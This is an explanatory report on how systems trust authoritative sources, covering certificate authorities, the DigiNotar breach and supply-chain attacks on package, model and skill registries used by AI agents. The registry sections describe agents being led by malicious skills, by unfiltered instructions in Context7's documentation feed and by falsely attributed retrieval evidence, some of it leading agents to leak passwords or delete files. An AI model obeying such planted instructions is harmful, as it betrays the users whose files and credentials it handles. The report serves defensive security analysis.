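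Thiel's report therefore also advised that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By September 2024 the AI company Runway had removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This stopped new downloads from that page, but people could still use copies they already had and models built from it.

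## Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar breach

Web browsers relied on authoritative sources long before AI assistants did. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser relies on a *certificate authority* (CA) to distinguish the bank from an impostor. A CA is an organization that vouches, by issuing a certificate, that a cryptographic key belongs to a given website. In 2011 an intruder took over a Dutch CA called DigiNotar and created hundreds of false certificates. Attackers used at least one of them to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browser makers and CAs have since added public logs and stricter checks, some of which could also work for the sources that AI systems use.

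### How a browser recognizes a website

A certificate is a small file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. The website's operator keeps the matching private key secret. The website of the Certificate Transparency project describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and asks a CA for a certificate.
2. The CA tests whether the operator controls the domain, for example by asking for a random value in the domain's public records.
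3. The CA signs a certificate containing the domain name and the public key.
4. When a browser connects, the website sends its certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
5. The browser follows a chain of signatures from the certificate to a *root certificate*, which has to be on a list of trusted CAs that came with the browser or operating system.

The system was weak because any CA on the list could vouch for any website. Cloudflare's *Introducing Certificate Transparency and Nimbus* (2018) gives the example of the Hong Kong Post Office, which could issue a certificate for gmail.com that every browser would accept. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, counted 160 trusted CAs in Firefox at the time. MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* reported that about 650 organizations could issue certificates in 2011. They were in some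 50 countries, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that any of these countries' governments could force a CA to create false certificates.

A browser needed only one CA to approve a certificate, so an attacker needed to defeat only the weakest CA, and having more CAs made the web less safe. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* describes each CA as a single point of failure for the whole system.

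### The breach and the weeks of silence

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries, and the Dutch government became an important customer. The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach, and its final report, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, gives these dates:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | The intruder breaks into two web servers running outdated software |
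| July 1 | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the CA servers |
| July 10 | The intruder creates the first false certificates, including one for Google's sites |
| July 19 | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and starts revoking them |
| August 4 | Heavy use of the false Google certificate begins in Iran |
| August 28 | A Gmail user posts a warning from Chrome on a Google help forum |
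| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| September 3 | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| September 20 | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a highly secured room, but the intruder reached them through the company's network. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, states that a single username and a weak password gave access to all the CA servers. The intruder also needed the CAs' private keys, which were stored in a separate device that staff unlocked with smartcards. Several keys were evidently already active, because the servers were using them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates.

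Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates for 53 names, including Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA. There may have been more. The servers stored their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could delete evidence, so a clean log did not prove that nothing had happened.

DigiNotar found the first false certificates only after staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the office's records. It had revoked more than 330 by the end of July and believed it had contained the attack, but it did not warn the public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later complained that DigiNotar had revoked some of the certificates six weeks earlier without telling it, according to btw.media. Some of those were for Mozilla's own sites. Princeton CITP's *DigiNotar Hack Highlights the Critical Failures of our SSL Web Security Model* (2011) concluded that the company seemed to have planned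 never to disclose the breach.

DigiNotar missed the false Google certificate because its CA software had no record of it. Browsers could check whether a certificate was still valid by querying a server, but that server was run by DigiNotar, the company that had been breached. It returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognize, as the technical standard then prescribed. It returned this response for the Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses.

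About 95 percent of these requests came from Iran. Most of the others seem to have come from proxies and similar services that hide a user's location. The number of victims is uncertain because several people can share an IP address and one person can use several. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attackers had probably planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into IP addresses, which sent people looking for Gmail to an impostor site. The attackers could then read messages, steal login details and use a victim's mailbox to reset passwords for other services.

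Chrome exposed the attack because it had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites should use, a technique known as *pinning*. On August 28, a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted a question about Chrome's warning. The list gave Chrome a second source to check the CA's certificate against, but this worked only because Google made both the browser and the websites. Pinning was too risky for most other sites, and by 2018 browser makers were abandoning it.

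### The Dutch government's dependence on DigiNotar

DigiNotar could not say which certificates were false, so blocking the known ones was not enough. Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple removed the company from their lists of trusted certificate authorities. This caused little disruption in most of the world. In a summary posted to a cryptography mailing list, Peter Gutmann counted about 700 ordinary public certificates from DigiNotar. Only 29 of them belonged to sites among the million most visited, and all 29 were in the Netherlands.

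The Dutch government had much more to lose. Its websites used DigiNotar certificates, as did the notaries who registered house sales and the systems that exchanged official data. At first the government accepted DigiNotar's assurance that it had dealt with the intrusion. After Fox-IT found otherwise, officials held an all-night crisis meeting and stopped using the company's certificates. The government and other users had to replace 58,000 certificates. To limit the disruption, the government asked browser makers to delay removing DigiNotar.

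The government also took control of DigiNotar's operations. DigiNotar revoked the official certificates on September 28 and most of the remaining public ones on November 1, but the tax administration kept using its certificates with extra security measures. Each week of delay gave offices more time to replace their certificates but would have left browser users elsewhere exposed to forgeries.

### Certificate Transparency

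Some researchers wanted browsers to stop relying on a single CA to vouch for a site. A system called Convergence would have relied on the judgment of many independent observers instead. One objection, raised in the comments on Princeton CITP's analysis, was that ordinary users would struggle to decide which observers to trust. Preventing every false certificate was also difficult, because CAs need some discretion. Educated Guesswork gives the example of an owner who has lost the keys to a domain and needs a person to help recover it, a procedure that someone else could abuse.

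Browser makers and CAs settled on making false certificates easier to find. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed a set of public logs that anyone could read and that operators could add to but not secretly alter. The system now works like this:

1. After checking the domain, the CA creates a *precertificate*. It holds the same information as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
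2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, which different organizations run.
3. Each log immediately returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, a promise to include the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
4. The CA puts these signed promises in the final certificate and gives it to the website.
5. The browser checks the promises when it connects. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
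6. Programs called monitors read the new log entries and alert website owners to certificates they may not have requested.

Without step 5, a dishonest CA could leave a false certificate out of the logs. Chrome required logging for certificates issued after April 30, 2018, and Apple for those issued after October 15, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*.

### Proving that a log is honest

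A log operator could still cheat by leaving out a certificate or by showing different lists to different people. The logs guard against this with a *hash tree*, which is built from hashes like those LAION computed to detect swapped images.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, d1 to d8, and H is the hash function. The log's software hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

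- h1 = H(d1), h2 = H(d2), and so on to h8
- h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

The log signs the root and publishes it. To prove that it contains d3, it needs to supply only three other hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone who has d3 can then do the rest:

1. Compute h3 from d3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
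3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 to get the root.

If the answer matches the signed root, d3 is in the log. This is a *proof of inclusion*. A forger would have to find other data that produced the same hashes, which is not feasible with current computers. Doubling the number of certificates adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes and one with a billion needs about 30.

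A *proof of consistency* shows that the operator has not changed or deleted older entries. Suppose the log had six certificates yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root was H(h1234, h56), and today's is H(h1234, H(h56, h78)). The log supplies h1234, h56 and h78. A checker computes yesterday's root from the first two and today's from all three. If both match, the first six certificates are unchanged.

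The operator might also show one tree to a website's owner and another to an attacker's victim. Independent auditors can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different roots for a log of the same size prove misconduct, because the operator signed both. In 2016 the Spanish CA Izenpe accidentally produced two conflicting versions of its log after using the log's signing key for testing, and it lost its status as a log operator.

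Browsers can accept a signed promise without waiting for a proof of inclusion, so a false certificate may work for up to a day before it has to appear in the log. Once it appears, someone still has to notice it and persuade the CA to revoke it or browser makers to block it. Under today's rules, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to log the Google certificate for Chrome to accept it. Google could then have found it within about a day of its creation, instead of 49 days later, but the attackers could still have used it in the meantime.

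### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Someone impersonating the service could track people's browsing or send them to the wrong sites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

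Fina said it had created the certificates for internal tests and entered the wrong address. It had revoked nine of the 12 before the case became public, five of them within about half an hour, but it had kept making the same mistake. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Google, Apple and Mozilla did not.

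The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for more than 18 months, even though it operates such logs and sells a service that includes certificate alerts. Cloudflare said that its monitoring did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, that it had not enabled alerts for all its domains, and that it received too many notices about its own certificates for staff to review. A post on the forum Hacker News raised the problem on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare then misclassified two private reports before its staff saw Youfu Zhang's public *Incident Report* (2025) on September 3.

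The logs made further errors easy to find once people started looking. Within about a day and a half, other readers had found a Fina certificate for an Oracle address and several for private addresses or malformed names. But Cloudflare called its own discovery lucky. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require certificates to be logged, so some could have accepted Fina's certificates even if those certificates had never been logged.

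### Checking a domain from several places

An attacker can also trick a CA into issuing a false certificate. Internet networks exchange information about where to send traffic, and an attacker can announce a false route. The CA's test of who controls a domain then reaches the attacker's server, which supplies the expected answer.

In July 2024 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted without opposition to require tests from several network locations. Its *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites both attacks that used false routes to obtain certificates and Princeton University research on how to prevent them. A false route often affects only part of the internet, so a test from elsewhere may still reach the real website and reveal the discrepancy.

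CAs had to start making the extra checks in March 2025. Since September 15, 2025, they have had to refuse a certificate if the remote checks do not support the first check, according to the American CA SSL.com in *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) Arrives* (2025). The number of locations starts at two and rises to three in March 2026, four in June and five in December, according to the schedule published by SwissSign, a Swiss CA.

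All the locations test the same domain, so they protect against interference along the network path but not against an attacker who controls the domain. They also would not have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, who could create certificates without going through the checks. If a false route spreads across the whole internet, every location may get the same wrong answer. The ballot relies on separate routing defenses to reduce that risk.

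### Who governs the authorities

The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which certificate authorities (CAs) their products trust. Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google each run a *root program* with its own list and conditions. CAs usually have to pass outside audits and follow the rules of the CA/Browser Forum. Each rule needs the support of two-thirds of the CAs that vote and a majority of the browser makers.

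A browser maker can also act alone. After the DigiNotar breach, Mozilla gave CAs eight days to complete a list of security checks and told them that participation in its program was "at our sole discretion". Today CAs are expected to publish reports on their mistakes, and competitors, researchers and browser makers can question those reports in public. The logs supply much of the evidence. They showed that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates and that Symantec had wrongly issued thousands, and browser makers removed both.

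Removal no longer has to be as abrupt as it was for DigiNotar. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large CA. Keyfactor's *Google's Distrust in Entrust* attributes the decision to repeated rule violations and failures to make promised improvements, rather than a single break-in. The block started on November 12, 2024, and applied to new certificates, so existing customers had time to switch. Mozilla took similar action, and Entrust arranged to supply customers with certificates from SSL.com.

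The logs help enforce such a cutoff. A CA can write a false date in its own certificate, but it cannot backdate a timestamp that an independent log has signed. Chrome is now using log timestamps this way against the Indian CA eMudhra. On October 17, 2026, a researcher reported that eMudhra had generated eight of its keys with almost no randomness, so outsiders could easily work out the private keys. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), published three days later, said Chrome had already blocked the keys without users having to update or restart the browser.

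Chrome also removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates. eMudhra decided to stop issuing website certificates worldwide, but did not satisfactorily answer questions about how it had handled its other keys. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* then announced a cutoff date for certificates under the remaining root. The response was much faster than in 2011, though again the CA itself had not raised the alarm.

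Severe penalties may give CAs a reason to hide their failures. In 2011, a reader of Princeton CITP's analysis argued that a company facing the loss of its whole business has little left to lose by lying. Gutmann cites a later study suggesting that as many as 14 commercial CAs had been compromised at some time, and found no evidence that any of them had told users. But the Dutch telecom company KPN suspended its certificate business and notified the government when it discovered a breach soon after DigiNotar's. Public logs reduce the temptation to hide false certificates, but they would not have revealed eMudhra's weak keys unless someone had tested the keys.

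This system also concentrates power in a few companies. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3 that Chrome will reject certificates that depend on P-256 CA keys from March 15, 2027, as part of a move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Affected websites must replace their certificates or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. The reason is sensible, but a mistaken decision by Google could make many genuine websites hard to reach.

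### How far the comparison with AI data sources goes

Several of these measures could work for factual data. A curator could publish every change in a log that outside organizations keep, and an AI system could reject any entry missing from it. The log would show what had changed and when, but not whether the new entry was true. For personal data such as death records, publishing every change would raise privacy problems that website certificates mostly avoid. Some software registries, where privacy is less of an obstacle, have adopted similar logs.

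The main difficulty for an AI system is checking its data. A CA can test control of a domain in seconds by asking for a random value, and it can repeat the test from five places. An AI system has no comparable test for whether a person has died or how many people are out of work, so it has to rely on other people's reports.

Certificates also have an obvious person to check them, because a website's owner should know which ones it requested. Small sites may not keep track, though, and even Cloudflare failed to. Sam Altman could easily have recognized the false date of death on Google's panel, but nobody is in the same position to check a country's unemployment rate. An expert might suspect the number is wrong but be unable to prove it.

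The threat of removal would be weaker too. Websites can get an equivalent certificate from another CA, which is why browser makers could drop Entrust without taking its customers offline. A national statistics agency often has no substitute, so an AI company that stopped using its figures would have to rely on poorer estimates or leave questions unanswered.

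## Package, model and tool registries used by AI agents

AI agents fetch software by name from several kinds of registry. The Python Package Index (PyPI) supplies Python packages, Hugging Face supplies models, and ClawHub supplies *skills*, bundles of instructions and scripts that extend the AI agent OpenClaw. Each registry is an authoritative source because agents normally run or read whatever it returns.

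A package runs on the user's computer, often with access to files and passwords. A malicious skill may not need harmful code, because the agent may follow its written instructions.

Harm can reach users by four main routes:

| Route | What happens | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen publisher account | An attacker publishes a harmful version under the real name | LiteLLM on PyPI, 2026 |
| Reused abandoned name | A stranger registers a name that other systems still request | Models on Hugging Face, 2025 |
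| Look-alike name | A person or agent requests the wrong item | Skills on ClawHub, 2026 |
| Flaw in the registry | The registry delivers harmful text along with a genuine item | Context7, 2026 |

### Stolen credentials and the LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. It gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, often because another AI tool depends on it. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions under its name.

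Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the attack to a security scanner. The two run the company behind LiteLLM, and they presented this account as their understanding at the time:

1. Attackers compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws.
2. LiteLLM's automated build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran the harmful copy.
3. The build system kept its publishing credentials where Trivy could read them.
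4. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

PyPI requires publishers to use two-factor authentication, but build systems can publish with only a token. Both malicious versions of the package searched for passwords, cloud-computing keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In one version, the malware ran as soon as someone installed the package, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about such attacks.

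Accounts differ on how long the harmful versions were available. LiteLLM's figure is about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. Willison cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts imply roughly similar rates, about 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so the main difference is in the length of time. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI blocked the downloads itself and its report gives the time of each stage.

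Users sent PyPI 13 reports of the malware, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Callum McMahon, who sent one of the reports, used Anthropic's Claude to help confirm the malware in an isolated copy.

LiteLLM then began to separate publishing from testing and scanning, and to replace its stored credentials with short-lived ones. In July 2026 PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old. This rule protects old releases, but it would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, which used new version numbers.

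### Abandoned names on Hugging Face

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". If the author deletes the account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model under the old title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that such a model could reach users of Google's and Microsoft's AI services.

Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models, still listed several models as verified after their authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. Researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. Google's approval of the original model stayed attached to the name, so it applied to the replacement too. When the researchers deployed the replacement through Vertex AI, they got into the computing environment that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's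 Azure AI Foundry.

The problem is harder to notice when an author has transferred a model to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so programs keep working and developers have no reason to update them. If the old account then disappears and a stranger registers its name, a model the stranger uploads under the old name takes precedence over the redirect. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

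The researchers did this as a demonstration and removed the harmful code afterwards. A name remains exposed as long as other systems keep requesting it, which could be years. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have gone, to prevent users from deploying them. Saraf and Balassiano described no comparable change at Hugging Face, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

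### Look-alike skills on ClawHub

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill on ClawHub in early 2026 required only one file of instructions and an account more than a week old. The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on the site and found that 341 of them, or 12 percent, were malicious. One campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335.

Of the malicious skills, 29 had names that imitated ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb". Most of the others were named after things a user might search for, such as a tool for summarizing YouTube videos. Their instructions had the user first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency. By February 16, Koi had raised its count to 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700. Another security team had already attributed at least 1,184 to 12 accounts, so the full number is uncertain.

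ClawHub responded by scanning every skill. OpenClaw announced that the service VirusTotal would compare each skill's hash with those of known files and have a language model analyze what the skill does. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan rates as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that the scan could miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

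Despite the scans, Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills still available on ClawHub between February and May 2026. One had evaded the scanners with 22 megabytes of filler text, which made the file too large for many of them to process. Another security company had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and on June 1 it announced additional screening with a tool from NVIDIA.

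Other registries that scan their skills have similar gaps. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three of them, including ClawHub. The study's detector flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and human reviewers confirmed 400. More than a third of its alarms were false, so a registry that blocked every flagged skill would remove many harmless ones.

Popularity is a poor guide to safety, because attackers can fake it. In May 2026 someone uploaded a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with added malware to Hugging Face under the name "Open-OSS". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the repository was among the site's top trending items. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure that HiddenLayer considered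 almost certainly inflated. Hugging Face removed the repository.

AI agents give attackers another way to exploit look-alike names, because a language model may invent a name or alter the one a user gave. An attacker who guesses the resulting name can register it in advance. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) studied this risk and includes ClawHub's reply of May 16. ClawHub acknowledged the risk but argued that registering a name was not enough, since an attacker would also have to get past its scans. The next day, according to Unit 42, an account published two skills that got past the scans. ClawHub was also considering reserving high-risk names and having agents check an item's details before installing it.

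### Harmful instructions in Context7's documentation

Context7 supplies coding agents with up-to-date documentation for software libraries. The security company Noma found a flaw in it that showed an agent can request the right library from the right service and still receive something harmful. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that users had downloaded Context7's server more than 8 million times.

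The flaw was in a feature for adding custom instructions for AI systems. The server passed these instructions on without filtering them, so an attacker could make an agent send out passwords or delete files when it had only looked up a library. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions through 2.1.2 as affected. Noma disclosed a weakness rather than a known attack, so the download count indicates only how many systems may have been exposed.

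### Fixing a version by its hash

A developer can *pin* an item by recording the hash of its contents. The installer then rejects any file with a different hash, even if it has the right name. On Hugging Face, a developer can pin a model to a *commit*, a saved state of its files identified by a hash. A stranger who took over the model's name could not reproduce that commit, so the request would fail instead of returning the stranger's model.

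Pinning would have protected many LiteLLM users. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of installations fetched the latest version automatically. Hnyk found that 88 percent of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the harmful versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) notes that its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected because its build used pinned versions.

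Checking a package's version number gives weaker protection than checking its hash. Before PyPI's July rule, an attacker with a publisher's credentials could have added a harmful file to an old release, and an installer that checked only the version number might have accepted it.

A hash shows only that a file has not changed, so a developer who pins a harmful file will keep getting it. The hash also does not cover anything the file downloads later. One of the skills Unit 42 found gave financial advice and downloaded a list of products from its publisher's website each time it ran. The publisher could change what the agent recommended, and earn commissions on it, without changing the skill. Pinning Context7 would likewise not fix the content it delivers, since its purpose is to provide current documentation.

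Pinning helps least when an agent chooses a new package by itself, because nobody has reviewed the package and recorded a hash for the agent to compare it with.

### Build records and public logs

A signed build record, or *attestation*, links a package to the source code behind it. PyPI has supported these records since 2024. For a project on GitHub, a website where developers store and build software, the process is roughly this:

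1. GitHub's build service makes the package from a particular version of the source code.
2. The service receives a short-lived token that identifies the project and the build procedure.
3. Sigstore, a signing service, uses that identity to sign a record containing the package's hash and origin.
4. Sigstore adds the record to a public log, much like the logs for website certificates.
5. Anyone who downloads the package can compare its hash with the record.

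Such a record could have exposed the LiteLLM attack if the project had already been publishing this way. The attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, so those versions would have had no matching build record. But an installer has to check for the record and treat its absence as a warning. Someone also has to monitor public logs. Cloudflare missed unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1 even though they appeared in such logs.

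Attackers can also take over the build process. On May 11, 2026, attackers compromised 84 files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for build records, explains that the attackers stole a genuine identity token from the build machine's memory. Their packages therefore came with cryptographically valid build records.

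Several reports described these records as meeting Build Level 3, one of SLSA's stricter standards. SLSA replied that the build service had not met that level's requirements for isolating builds from each other. Better isolation can make such a token harder to steal, but a user who checked only the signature would have accepted the malware.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for distributing software safely even if an attacker steals some of the signing keys. It divides the power to approve an update among four main roles:

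| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The keys for each role and the number of signatures required |
| Targets | The names and hashes of files that users may install |
| Snapshot | The current version of each list, so an attacker can't mix old lists with new ones |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest |

The timestamp key has to be online because it signs often. Someone who stole it could hide new updates for a while but could not approve a harmful file. Root keys sign rarely, so their holders can keep them offline.

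Suppose five people, A to E, each hold one root key, and the rules require three signatures. A thief who steals the keys of A and B can't replace the list of trusted keys, because two signatures are too few. C, D and E can sign a new list that removes the stolen keys, and users' software will accept it. The group could also still sign new lists if A and B lost their keys.

If each key had a 5 percent chance of theft in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing at least three would be

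10(0.05³)(0.95²) + 5(0.05⁴)(0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent.

The numbers 10 and 5 are the number of ways to choose three and four keys out of five, respectively. A single key would have a 5 percent risk, about 43 times as high. Requiring all five signatures would make theft even harder, but one lost key would block any change.

The calculation fails if the thefts are not independent, so five keys on the same computer would give little more protection than one. LiteLLM, for example, kept its credentials for PyPI and two other distribution services in one environment, where a single harmful scanner could read them all.

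With TUF, a registry can also let each publisher sign its own files. If a package needs only one signing key, an attacker who steals that key can publish malware under the package's name. Requiring signatures from several maintainers would help, but it would slow every release and would not work for packages with one maintainer.

### Harmful releases from the rightful publisher

These signatures do not show that the code is safe. Willison summarizes Filippo Valsorda's survey of 18 attacks on open-source software in 2024 and 2025. In three, a maintainer had given access to someone who later proved untrustworthy. That person was authorized to publish, so the registry had no stolen key to detect. Requiring three signatures out of five would not help either if the signers missed the malware.

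In 2024, polyfill.io, a service that supplied code to more than 100,000 websites, began delivering malware after its domain changed owners. The malware came from the domain's legal owner, but pinning could protect users who already had a safe copy.

Detecting such a release requires someone to examine what the code does. Automated scans can help, but ClawHub's experience shows that attackers can easily get past them. Limiting what the software can access would reduce the damage from undetected malware. A program that summarizes videos, for example, rarely needs a user's passwords.

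### Security repairs and waiting periods

A pinned version stays the same even after researchers find a dangerous flaw in it. Developers therefore have to choose between a new release that might contain malware and an old one with known flaws.

One compromise is to wait a few days before installing a new release. Since April 2026, pip, the standard installer for Python packages, has let users set this delay in days. A three-day wait would have avoided both harmful versions of LiteLLM and an attack on another package, telnyx, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

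Delaying an update leaves systems exposed for longer when the release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. Two common updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the waiting period for security updates by default. This exception works only if someone has identified the flaw and listed the fix correctly.

Waiting also depends on other people finding the malware first. Users who installed or inspected LiteLLM helped expose the malware in it within hours, and fewer people would catch malware this way if everyone waited. Researchers who scan new uploads would still catch some attacks, but malware designed to stay inactive for a week could outlast a three-day wait. For most systems, the best balance is probably to pin hashes, wait a few days before ordinary updates, and install fixes for known flaws immediately.

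### Supply-chain checks for retrieved documents

Planting a false document in a retrieval database resembles planting malware in a registry. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes treating documents like software packages. Each would carry a signed record of its hash, source and date, and the system would reject new documents without a valid signature.

The system would also favor more authoritative sources by multiplying a document's similarity to the question by a trust score of 1.0 for federal laws, 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments. An agency page with a similarity of 0.70 would score 0.56 and rank above a public comment with a similarity of 0.90, which would score 0.27.

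Signatures can't stop an employee with a valid key, so the design also checks the content of new documents. It looks for conflicts with authoritative documents, a lack of supporting documents, and claims far from the usual content on a subject.

Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages with 200 questions and 63 planted documents. Signatures alone stopped every attack by outsiders, but insiders with valid keys succeeded on 8 to 11 percent of questions, the same as with no defense. The full system and the content checks without signatures both stopped all of these attacks, so the test does not show how much the signatures added.

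The design did worse when an insider altered documents already in the database. Changing one number in each of 20 passages, such as 1788 to 1789, produced wrong answers for 17.5 percent of questions. The content checks missed every change because they examined only new documents. Patil suggests pinning the hash of each approved document, which would catch silent edits but require someone to approve every genuine update.

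Patil also argues mathematically that the success rate for outsiders can't exceed the rate without the defense multiplied by the share of documents that are unsigned. That limit looks too optimistic, because Zou and colleagues needed only five passages among millions to mislead a model. Even a small unsigned part of a database could be enough if attackers could add to it.

The test was small and simulated the signatures instead of using a working signing system. Most government documents do not yet have suitable signatures, although the US Government Publishing Office signs those in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The content checks may also struggle to tell real policy changes from attacks. A new tax allowance is close in subject to last year's but gives a different number, as a subtle attack would. If an agency itself signed and published a false figure, the document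 would pass the signature check and receive a high trust score.

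## America.gov and other systems that defer to official sources

Patil's filter ranks government documents above public comments because its designer set the scores that way. Language models also tend to favor government sources without such instructions. This preference helps against outsiders who plant false pages, but not when a government changes its own pages. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) withdrew its long-standing statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Ten months later the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official sources.

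### How models rank their sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of claims that contradicted each other. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers invented the people, buildings and organizations in the claims, so the models could not fall back on what they had learned in training. They invented the sources as well. The test worked like this:

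1. The model receives two tables about the same invented person, which differ in one detail, such as the date of birth.
2. It has to choose between the two dates, and the researchers record the probability it gives each one.
3. The researchers ask again with a source named beside each table, for example a civil registry and a newspaper.
4. They repeat both steps with the tables in the opposite order, because models tend to favor an answer for its position.

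The preference for a source is the change in probability between steps 2 and 3:

SP = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model first gives answer A a probability of 50 percent, then 70 percent once the registry's name appears beside A and the newspaper's beside B. SP is then 0.20. The researchers averaged SP over 7,440 pairs of claims.

Overall, the models favored government agencies most, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users least. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 gave more weight to a claim with a named source than to one without, and they tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually picked one of the two claims.

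The ranking is sensible, since a civil registry is more likely than a stranger to know someone's date of birth. But the models saw only a name beside a table, with nothing to show that the registry had published it. The AuthChain attack on retrieval systems already exploits this by attributing false evidence to an authority.

Models could switch to a claim from a less credible source when that claim was repeated, much as people believed the scammers' phone numbers more after seeing them on several sites. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2 percent with extra training that kept at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences. A model trained this way would be harder to sway with copied posts but would also keep favoring the government source when that source was wrong.

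A model's answer about which source is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will favor when the two conflict. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one source as more credible but favored the other.

None of these results measure how a current model treats the CDC, because the agencies were fictional and the models are now old. A current model has also been trained on a lot of text about vaccines, which may affect its answers more than the name of the source does.

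### Statistics that only look credible

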